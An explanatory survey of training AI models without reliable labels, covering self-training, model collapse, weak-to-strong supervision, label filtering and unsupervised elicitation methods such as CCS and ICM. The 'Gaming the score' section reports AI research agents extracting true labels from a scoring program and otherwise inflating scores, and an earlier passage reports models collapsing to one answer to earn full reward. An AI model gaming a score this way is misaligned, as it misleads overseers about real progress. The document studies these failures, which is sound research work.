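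The later rounds added little. The 44.1 percent figure comes from the best of four runs that used different thresholds in the third round. The four averaged 42.4 percent, compared with 42.2 percent for the equivalent runs after two rounds. A developer without the correct answers wouldn't know which threshold to choose.

The model judged solutions poorly at first. Given 50 right solutions and 50 wrong ones, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. This slight preference for right solutions was enough to start the loop. After one round of training on the puzzles, it accepted 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones, so the training had also made it a better judge.

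Training made correct answers more frequent but barely increased the number of puzzles the model could solve, as the theory of sharpening predicts. Over three rounds, the share of puzzles solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 31.0 to 44.1 percent, while the share solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose only from 78.0 to 78.8 percent.

Qi and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge explained what was wrong and the model revised its solution, up to four times. Each training pair consisted of a rejected solution and the accepted revision that followed it. This raised Gemma 3 12B from 47.5 to 52.8 percent, close to the 53.6 percent it reached with true answers. The run with true answers did not use revisions, though, so true answers combined with feedback might have done better. The same method left the 1B model at its original 7.8 percent. In 100 examples, one step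 of revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong solutions but made 12 right ones wrong.

Results for another model family were much weaker. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 17.3 to 19.4 percent with its own verdicts and to 30.6 percent with true answers, so its own verdicts produced only about 16 percent of the gain that true answers did. Gemma 3 4B also improved little when trained on a mixed set of reasoning problems, including proofs and science questions. Its score on MATH500 rose from 75.8 to 77.4 percent, and it didn't improve on school-level word problems. Doubling the number of training pairs from 20,000 to 40,000 helped little or not at all. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model can't reliably tell a sound open-ended solution from a plausible but flawed one.

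### Using an unreliable answer as a hint

One way to limit the harm from wrong pseudo-labels is to avoid training on them directly. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the model only topic names, such as "abstract algebra". The model writes a question, its reasoning and an answer. It must then reach the same answer in a fresh attempt and for a paraphrase of the question. The method also drops questions the model already answers consistently, since they would teach it little.

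Training uses two versions of the model. The student receives only the question, while the teacher, a running average of the student's recent versions, also receives the reasoning and the suggested answer. The student generates a solution, and at every token the algorithm moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the suggested answer looks implausible, it may hardly change the teacher's probabilities.

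In one test, Sick and colleagues turned off their method's filters and made 75 percent of the training answers wrong. The method still raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, from 37.5 to 40.8 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 33.1 percent. With the filters on and no wrong answers added, the method raised accuracy to 47.7 percent.

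Most of that larger gain probably comes from eliciting ability the model already had. When the original model was allowed to reason in writing before it answered, it already scored 69.9 percent, and self-training raised this only to 71.1. The model scored highest after seven rounds, then settled at 46.2 percent, its score after both 12 and 20 rounds. When Sick and colleagues trained one model on three subject areas together, its score on MATH-500, which they had not targeted, fell by 4.9 points.

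The paper states that the method can only amplify existing knowledge. The filter measures how consistent the model's outputs are, so consistent errors still enter the training data. The experiments used hand-picked topics and only small models, and the paper calls for a way to decide when to stop without labels.

### Learning to agree on a wrong answer

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting discards most of the information in the responses, since a vote of 33 to 31 gives the same label as a vote of 64 to 0. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40 percent, one wrong answer has 35 percent, and the rest is spread over many other answers. A vote among 64 responses then picks the right answer only about two-thirds of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failure in which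 a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote from round to round, much like the semantic drift in NELL.

Shafayat and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward at first improved their models about as much as training with known answers. After longer training, accuracy suddenly collapsed. The models had learned to give the same final answer to every question, so all their responses agreed and earned the full reward. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen nearly perfect training. In their experiments, using a small labelled set to decide when to stop early avoided the collapse, but such a set is also an external check.

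*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the model's responses strongly agree on it, and using unlikely answers as negative examples. This reduces the damage from close votes but doesn't protect against a mistake that nearly every response shares. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds an outside tool to check the answers, which can correct a shared mistake, but the model then no longer learns only from its own judgements. Researchers still lack a general way to tell when majority-vote labels are safe to use. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the lack of a formal account of their reliability as an obstacle to designing better methods.

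### Model collapse

A self-training loop can also deteriorate without a judge. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained models on the unfiltered output of earlier models. Rare kinds of output disappeared first, and later models produced a narrower and less accurate version of the original data.

Part of the cause is chance. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 100 will miss it 90 percent of the time. When it does, a model that copies the frequencies in the sample will give the event a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it from that model's output.

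The simplest continuous example is a normal distribution, or Gaussian. Draw 100 samples from it and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which uses the samples' own mean and their average squared distance from that mean. Then draw 100 samples from the new Gaussian, and repeat. Because the samples are slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, the fitted variance is on average too small by a factor of 1 − 1/100. After t rounds,

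expected variance = original variance × 0.99ᵗ

which leaves about 37 percent after 100 rounds. The other 63 percent has turned into uncertainty about the mean, which moves a little in each round and has nothing to pull it back. A typical run does worse than the average suggests, because a few runs with a large variance raise the average. The median is only about 13 percent. Correcting the formula for the variance would keep the average at 100 percent, but the median would still fall to roughly 36 percent.

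### Keeping the original data

In a 2024 paper, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that this kind of loop throws away its old data in every round, which developers have no reason to do. They compared it with a loop that adds each model's output to all earlier data, including the original human data. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows without limit if new data replaces the old, but stays below a fixed bound if the data accumulates. Their experiments with language and image models showed the same difference.

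The Gaussian shows why. If each round adds 100 samples to the pool, the new samples make up only 1/t of the pool in round t. They therefore move the mean 1/t as far as they would alone, and the expected loss of variance is 1/t² as large:

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/100) × (1 − 1/400) × (1 − 1/900) × …

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total loss of variance is at most about 1.6 percent, however many rounds there are. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is above 98 percent of the original, compared with 37 percent when each round discards the old samples. Dey and Donoho later showed that the same factor of π²/6 applies to a wide class of statistical models.

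Accumulating data takes more compute each round because the training set keeps growing. Kazdan and colleagues studied a compromise in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a fixed-size sample from it. The original data makes up a shrinking share of each sample, and they found a slow decline instead of a rapid collapse. Even when the error is bounded, it can be large. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The review by Qi and colleagues cites evidence that synthetic data stops helping, or starts to do harm, above a certain share of the training mix.

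These results mostly concern training loops that don't filter the model's outputs. Song and colleagues cite evidence that a reliable judge can prevent collapse, but a model that judges its own outputs may discard rare right answers along with the errors. Keeping the original data preserves the variety of human text but doesn't solve this problem, because the starting model learned from that text too and still ranked the wrong answer above the right one.

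Adding new questions can help when self-training stops improving a model. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model without labels to reason about remote-sensing images. On a fixed set of questions, test accuracy rose from 63.2 percent after the first round to 71.3 percent after the sixth, by which point it had nearly levelled off. Accuracy kept rising when the researchers kept enlarging the set, so they attribute the plateau mainly to the limited data.

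## Experiments with a deliberately weak supervisor

A model that judges its own answers can't correct a mistake it makes consistently. An outside supervisor might, but people supervising a superhuman model would often know less about the task than the model does. Researchers can't directly measure how well such supervision would work, because nobody would have the right answers to score it with. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI therefore ran a smaller version of the experiment, with a small model in place of the human supervisors and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

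### A small model in place of people

For each task, they took these steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of a dataset, using ground-truth labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels, to find the ceiling.

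The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers, so a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The researchers tested them on three kinds of task. For the language tasks, they turned 22 datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. In the chess puzzles, the models had to find the best move. In reward modelling, they had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a human rater preferred.

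| Task | PGR after plain fine-tuning | Trend as the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and above 0.4 for some small gaps between the models | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Changes little |

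Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, but the results were weakest on reward modeling, which matters most in practice because developers use reward models to train assistants. Burns and colleagues therefore conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

PGR can also make weak supervision look more useful than it is, because it compares the student with the supervisor rather than with the student before training. In chess, some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

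### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards the supervisor's mistakes as well as its correct labels. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for keeping its own opinion:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer, rounded to yes or no)

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The two terms are equivalent to one penalty with a blended target. Suppose the supervisor gives a correct answer a probability of 30 percent and the student gives it 90 percent. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 30 percent. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 100, or 82.5 percent, so the student hardly moves. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which presumably gives the student time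 to learn from the supervisor what the task is.

For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made smaller students slightly worse.

The method is partly self-training, since three-quarters of the target in the example is the student's own answer. It would preserve a confident mistake as much as a correct answer, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. It also uses a little outside information, because the rounding threshold is set so that exactly half the answers in each batch count as "yes". This is appropriate only because the researchers had balanced the datasets. They report that this made little difference for most datasets but a significant difference for a few.

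### A chain of intermediate models

In chess, students recovered more of the performance gap when they were only slightly larger than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues therefore placed two intermediate models between the smallest model and the final student. The smallest model supervised a somewhat larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next model in the chain. This recovered more of the gap, especially for the largest students. On language tasks the chain helped only a little in early tests, and in reward modelling it didn't help at all.

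The idea comes from a proposal that people supervise future systems by first aligning a model only slightly more capable than themselves, then using it to help align the next one. The chess result supports this idea only where a small step in capability works much better than a large one.

### How much the students copied

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. Oh and colleagues' theory describes a similar pattern, in which a student learns the true patterns before it memorises the mistakes. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, but finding that moment required true labels.

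Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. This encouraging result partly answers the question the theorems left open, at least for mistakes made by small language models.

Fine-tuning on weak labels also seems to make the correct answers easier to recover from the student's internal activations. Before the student was fine-tuned, a linear classifier trained on its activations with true labels reached 72 percent accuracy on a subset of the language tasks. After the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78 percent. Fine-tuning the whole student on true labels gave 82 percent.

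### Learning from many weak players

A group of people makes more varied mistakes than a single small model, which makes the same ones every time. Zhang and colleagues trained three chess networks on human games. Unlike GPT-4, these networks had no earlier training that might have taught them better play, yet two of them outplayed everyone in their training data, which the researchers call transcendence. The network trained on players rated up to 1000 chose Stockfish's preferred move 22.6 percent of the time when it sampled moves from its learned probabilities, and 29.6 percent when it nearly always played its most probable move.

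This removes random blunders, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it can also combine the strengths of players with different specialities. Suppose each of five players always finds the best move in a different fifth of positions and picks at random among 20 moves in the rest. Each player is right 24 percent of the time overall. In any position, a network that fits their games gives the best move a probability of 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/20, which is also 24 percent, and each other move 4 percent. Sampling from those probabilities is therefore no better than copying one player, but always choosing the most probable move is right every time.

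The researchers blame a lack of variety for the failure of the network trained on players rated up to 1500. They could measure variety only in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Those positions are mostly openings and endgames, so the measure leaves out most of the middle game. A small simulation supports this explanation more directly. Five experts labelled data using rules with different random errors, and the student beat the best expert only if the experts differed enough and the temperature was low.

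### Choosing among teachers

A developer with several weak supervisors has to decide how much to rely on each. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the most accurate supervisor can be the wrong choice, because a student doesn't inherit all of its supervisor's errors.

For example, suppose the price of a flat depends only on its size, and size is the student's only input. Teacher A prices flats facing the street 3 units too high and an equal number of others 3 units too low, so its average squared error is 9. Teacher B prices every flat 1 unit too high, so its average squared error is 1. Because the student isn't given the direction a flat faces, teacher A's errors cancel and its student learns the correct prices, while teacher B's student prices every flat 1 unit too high.

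Li and Cai's argument builds on the misfit bound and covers students whose predictions are a linear function of the labels they receive. They show that for these students, neither complete knowledge of how the teachers' raw errors relate to one another nor unlimited unlabelled data is enough to determine which teacher is best. They construct two situations with identical teachers and identical unlabelled data. In one, the first teacher's student has a squared error 1 higher than the teacher's, and in the other, the student's squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's.

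A few true labels can be enough to decide how to weight the teachers. With m teachers, the decision depends on at most m − 1 unknown numbers about the truth, however complex the student's representation is. With n true labels, the extra error from imperfect weights shrinks in proportion to (m − 1)/n. The experiments all use synthetic data, and fine-tuning a whole language model isn't linear in this sense, so it is unclear how often an accurate model is a poor teacher in practice.

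### Learning which labels to trust

Another approach keeps one teacher and drops its least reliable labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to estimate the probability that an answer is right from the teacher's activations as the teacher finishes writing it. The student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. The table shows results for Qwen3 models. The student has 14 billion parameters for knowledge and chess, and eight billion for mathematics.

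| Task | Teacher | Student before training | All labels equally likely to be used | Trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and science questions | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| AIME mathematics | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

On the knowledge questions, the student was already 27 points better than its teacher before training, so PGR would be 0.97 even without the filter. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure how much the student improves over its untrained self, as a share of the improvement from training on true labels. That share is 87 percent without the filter and 101 percent with it. In mathematics the filter added only 0.6 points. Qwen models can improve in mathematics even with random rewards, so the gain from the unfiltered labels may come partly from eliciting abilities the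 student already had.

In chess, trusted labels beat true labels by about four points, mainly because the filter selected better puzzles for training. When the researchers replaced the teacher's moves on these puzzles with the dataset's answers, the student scored 43.6 percent, almost as high as with the teacher's moves. The selected puzzles tended to be easier, although difficulty alone didn't explain the gain for the larger students. Also, some of the teacher's "mistakes" were good moves, because the dataset accepts only one answer per puzzle. In the OLMo 2 family, by contrast, a 13-billion-parameter student scored 41.5 percent with trusted labels and 54.5 percent with true ones.

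The filter also made a chain of models more effective. At the end of a chain that began with the smallest model, Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model reached 48.2 percent with the filter and 39.1 percent without it.

However, the trust function learns from true labels. For the knowledge questions and mathematics, these labels came from other datasets of the same kind, and for chess they came from a separate part of the same puzzle collection. People would therefore need to find checkable tasks that resemble the ones they can't check. The estimates transferred well between sets of multiple-choice questions but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice to chess.

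### When the student becomes its own teacher

Once a student has surpassed its teacher, its own labels are more accurate than the teacher's, but training on them can still make the next version worse. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained a student on a weaker model's labels for eight datasets covering skills such as mathematics, planning and fact-checking. They then had the student relabel the same data and trained a second version on the new labels. The second version got fewer answers right than the first.

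Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence and a loss of variety. The student had rejected some of the weak model's correct labels, and training on its own labels could only reinforce those errors. Mixing both sets of labels worked better than using the student's alone, but no better than using the weak model's alone. The confidence loss also trains a student on its own answers, but it keeps the supervisor's label in every target, and it helped on most of the language tasks. In the chess chains, each new student was also larger than the last, so it had knowledge that its teacher lacked.

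### Automated search for better methods

There are many ways to combine a weak teacher's labels with a strong student's knowledge, and trying them takes researchers a long time. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave this work to AI agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

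Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including one that needs no labels. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents made more progress when each was assigned a different research direction. Without this, they soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training.

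One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as a witness of uncertain reliability:

1. Ask the untrained student which response is better, using several prompts and both orders of the responses. Its average preference gives a starting probability.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, using clues such as its confidence and whether the student agrees. This step uses no true labels.
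3. Combine the two with Bayes' rule, which weighs the starting probability against the reliability of the new evidence.
4. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, then use its new predictions to repeat the process twice.

For example, suppose the student gives response A an 80 percent chance of being better, but the teacher labels B as better. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time on such examples, the probability that A is better becomes 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 73 percent. If the teacher is right 90 percent of the time, the probability falls to 31 percent. With a poor teacher, the labels therefore mostly reflect the student's original predictions.

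Another, much simpler method trained the student on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident in, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It had a PGR of 0.68. That such a simple method scored so high suggests that the human-tuned score of 0.23 was not hard to beat.

### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right. In programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked, and sorted solutions by which model had probably written them, since some models were right more often.

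The agents could also extract true labels from the scoring program. An agent would change its prediction for only one test example and see whether the PGR rose. If a test has 1,000 examples and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, one corrected prediction raises the PGR by 0.005, which is enough to reveal the answer. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

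These tricks were possible partly because the agents could request unlimited PGR scores, which the program computed from true labels. Unlimited scoring makes even an honest search misleading. If 100 versions of a method all had a true PGR of 0.5, and the scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best score would average about 0.75. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they in effect used their test set to choose methods as well as to test them. They found that capping submissions stopped the tricks only when the cap was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours. The comparison with human researchers is probably uneven too, since two people can't test as many ideas in a week as nine agents can.

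The figure of 0.97 is therefore likely to be too high, but the tests on other tasks show that it is not entirely an artefact. Wen and colleagues moved two methods from chat preferences to mathematics and programming, changing only their settings. The best method beat the human-tuned baselines on both. The other worked in mathematics but failed in programming, where the untrained student's own judgements were much weaker.

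A production-scale test was less successful. When the researchers applied the Bayesian method to Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset of helpfulness preferences, the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that their prompts failed to draw out the base model's preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels. They did not report a production test of the method that reached 0.97.

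Using true scores is a more serious problem if the aim is to supervise superhuman models. Developers would have to search for methods on tasks with known answers and hope the methods also work on tasks without known answers. The results so far suggest that some will and others won't, and researchers needed true labels to tell which.

### Testing the analogy

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiments may be easier than supervising a superhuman model.

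People's mistakes may be easier for a language model to copy than a small model's mistakes. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing, so it can probably predict what a person would say about a question, including when the person is wrong. It has had no comparable training in predicting the errors of a GPT-2-sized model.

In an extreme version of the experiment, every prompt included the supervisor's opinion, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match its training labels perfectly by repeating that opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. In another test, the supervisor had access to only some of the student's internal features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor.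 When the same number of mistakes were scattered at random instead, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

These results are the strongest reason to doubt that the main experiments will carry over to human supervisors. Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students, so a high PGR with small models doesn't guarantee a high PGR with people. Larger students copied fewer mistakes in the main experiments, but those were the mistakes of smaller models. Burns and colleagues warn that copying may be a bigger problem with human supervisors, which would make their results too optimistic. They suggest testing the analogy with real people, for example by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models. The chess networks offer some evidence about human errors. They removed the blunders that varied between players but probably kept those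 that most players shared.

The other difference is that the strong models had already seen people do the tasks well, which may have made their abilities unusually easy to elicit. GPT-4's training text probably included many science questions with correct answers, and the chess games in that text came only from players rated 1800 or higher.

In reply, Burns and colleagues tested image models pretrained on unlabelled pictures. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet. One student reached 60.7 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7 percent when trained on the true labels. A stronger student reached 64.2 and 74.9 percent. The PGRs were 0.58 and 0.42. Students can therefore surpass a supervisor without having seen examples of the correct labels. But people can easily name most objects in photographs, so the experiment doesn't test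 an ability that people lack.

### Strengthening the supervisor

People might avoid weak labels by labelling only the examples they find easy. Burns and colleagues tested this in chess by training models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on average, including on puzzles somewhat harder than the training ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, or slightly worse.

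Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to strengthen the supervisor instead. A person who can't answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model and combines their answers. The model then trains on the combined answers, so the person has better assistants in the next round. For example, someone who can add but finds 37 × 48 too hard could ask the copies for 30 × 48 and 7 × 48, then add 1,440 and 336 to get 1,776. Once the model can do such multiplications directly, the person can use them as steps in longer ones. The process resembles expert iteration in games, with the person and the model's copies in place of the search program.

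The supervisor's labels can then improve along with the student, so the student doesn't have to identify the wrong ones. But the method depends on people being able to split the question into parts that are easier than the whole. Errors can also add up. If a question has ten parts and each answer is right 98 percent of the time, all ten are right only 82 percent of the time. A model trained on the combined answers may carry the errors into the next round unless the person can spot them.

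Burns and colleagues regard such methods as complementary to their own. If a person with assistants can supply better labels, the student has fewer mistakes to overcome. A student that generalises well can then help with questions that the person still can't break into parts or whose answers they can't check.

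## Finding correct labels without any supervisor

A student that can predict its supervisor's mistakes tends to repeat them. One way to avoid this is to use no labels and search a model's predictions or activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text) for answers that are consistent with each other. The theory of coherence gives some reason to expect such answers to be right, although answers that share a mistake can be just as consistent.

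### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and it works as follows:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.
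3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the last word would be the most obvious difference between them.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true.

For each question, the probe's loss is

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

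The first term measures consistency, meaning how close the two probabilities come to adding up to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the lower probability towards zero. Always outputting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05.

A probe has zero loss if it gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one, or if it does the exact opposite. CCS can therefore sort texts into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy. Choosing the higher score uses a small amount of information from the true labels. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the true group in principle, since joining a true statement to a false one with "and" gives a false statement.

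Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on true labels. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed above 82 percent. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's answers, so the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers may have caused the drop.

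### Prominent features other than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Its probabilities always add up to one and it is always confident, so its loss is zero, even though its output doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

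The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing, and many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompts included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random, and the probes learned to predict her opinion.

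These results suggest that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Burns and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. A simpler method, which takes the direction in which the paired activations differ most, scored 70.1 percent, about a point below CCS, so the consistency rule contributed little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a different normalization to remove distracting features, but that normalization gave no appreciable improvement in a later test.

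### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stronger test of whether labels fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximization or ICM, looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. For a set of labelled examples D, they define

mutual predictability = Σ log P(label of example i | example i, all the other labelled examples)

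To compute each term, a program puts the other examples and their labels in the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to the label in question. The full score subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

A person supplies the rule for what counts as a contradiction. For mathematics, two different answers to one problem can't both be correct. For a pair of chat responses, A can't be better than B if B is better than A.

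Suppose the examples are four candidate answers to two sums: 5 + 7 = 12, 5 + 7 = 13, 9 + 6 = 15 and 9 + 6 = 14. Exactly one answer to each sum must be true, and α is 10. The table gives invented probabilities for four ways of labelling the answers. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels for 12, 13, 15, 14 | Probability of each label, given the others | α × mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
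|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 90% | −4.2 | 0 | −4.2 |
| False, true, false, true | 60% | −20.4 | 0 | −20.4 |
| All true | 95% | −2.1 | 4 | −6.1 |
| All false | 95% | −2.1 | 4 | −6.1 |

Without the penalty, the two uniform labellings would score best, because each label is very easy to predict when every answer has the same one. The second row reverses every correct label. These reversed labels are harder to predict because the model has learned from its training text that people call correct sums "true". The method can therefore usually identify which group is the true one, which is an advantage over CCS.

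The rule that Wen and colleagues used for mathematics is weaker than the one in this example, since it permits labelling every answer false. Which labels score best also depends on the weight α. At their starting value of 50, labelling everything true would score −14.3, higher than the correct labels at −21.1. They found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictory pairs directly.

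Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Choose eight examples and label them at random.
2. Choose another example, which may already have a label. Favour unlabelled examples that could contradict ones already in the set.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of labelling the pair and choose the one with the highest score.
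5. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T).
6. Lower T and return to step 2.

Step 5 comes from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some harmful changes early on so that it doesn't get stuck with the first fairly good solution. T falls from 10 to about 1.3 over the first 1,000 steps, which reduces the chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by two points from 82 percent to 21 percent.

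Starting with no labels gave nearly random results, because the model had too little context to identify the task. Starting with random labels for every example often trapped the search in a poor solution. Starting with eight labels was a compromise between the two. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately when all eight starting labels were wrong, because the search can revise them later.

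### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 models on three tasks: judging whether solutions to GSM8K's school-level word problems were correct, judging answers to TruthfulQA, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chat responses from Alpaca. The table shows accuracy on new examples after fine-tuning on each kind of label, with CCS for comparison.

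| Task | ICM's labels | Ground-truth labels | Crowd labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |

On the first two tasks, the model did almost as well without labels as with true ones. On Alpaca, it did better without labels than with crowd labels, but each crowd label came from one person, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four. The method can therefore beat individual annotators at predicting what a group prefers, but this result can't show that the model judges helpfulness better than people do, because people's votes defined the right answer.

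ICM's labels were also more useful than their accuracy suggests. Wen and colleagues randomly changed enough true labels to match ICM's accuracy, and the model did much worse with these labels in its prompt than with ICM's. They suspect that ICM's mistakes fit what the model has already learned about the task, whereas random mistakes conflict with it.

Without the rule against contradictions, the search nearly always gave every example the same label on Alpaca but rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

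All three datasets were public before Llama's developers trained it, so the model may have seen some of the answers. Wen and colleagues reply that the untrained models scored close to chance and that the tasks had a new format. The low scores are weak evidence, because a model can store answers that it doesn't give when asked directly.

### A test beyond human accuracy

Wen and colleagues also looked for a task at which language models are much better than people. They chose one in which the reader sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and says which is more likely to be the man's. Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, labelled 100 test pairs and reached 60 percent accuracy. The model reached about 80 percent, whether it was trained on ICM's labels or the true ones.

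The test's main weakness is that it used five annotators hired online, who are not the best people at this task. A specialist in writing style, or someone who had practised on pairs with known answers, might do much better. The sample size of 100 pairs is a lesser problem, because chance could move the human score by about ten points in either direction, which would still leave it well below 80 percent.

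The task also suits the method unusually well. A pretrained model was trained on an enormous amount of writing by men and women, often with clues to who wrote it, and can combine many weak clues such as topics and word choice. The test therefore shows that, without labelled examples, a model can use an ability most people lack. It provides little evidence about tasks such as judging a new scientific argument, where the model may not have learned the relevant ability from its training text.

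### An assistant trained without human labels

In a larger test, Wen and colleagues trained a reward model for a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the pretrained model label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The conversations were too long for many to fit in one prompt, so they used a variant of the method. It splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on the current labels of all but one part, uses that model to relabel the remaining part, and repeats.

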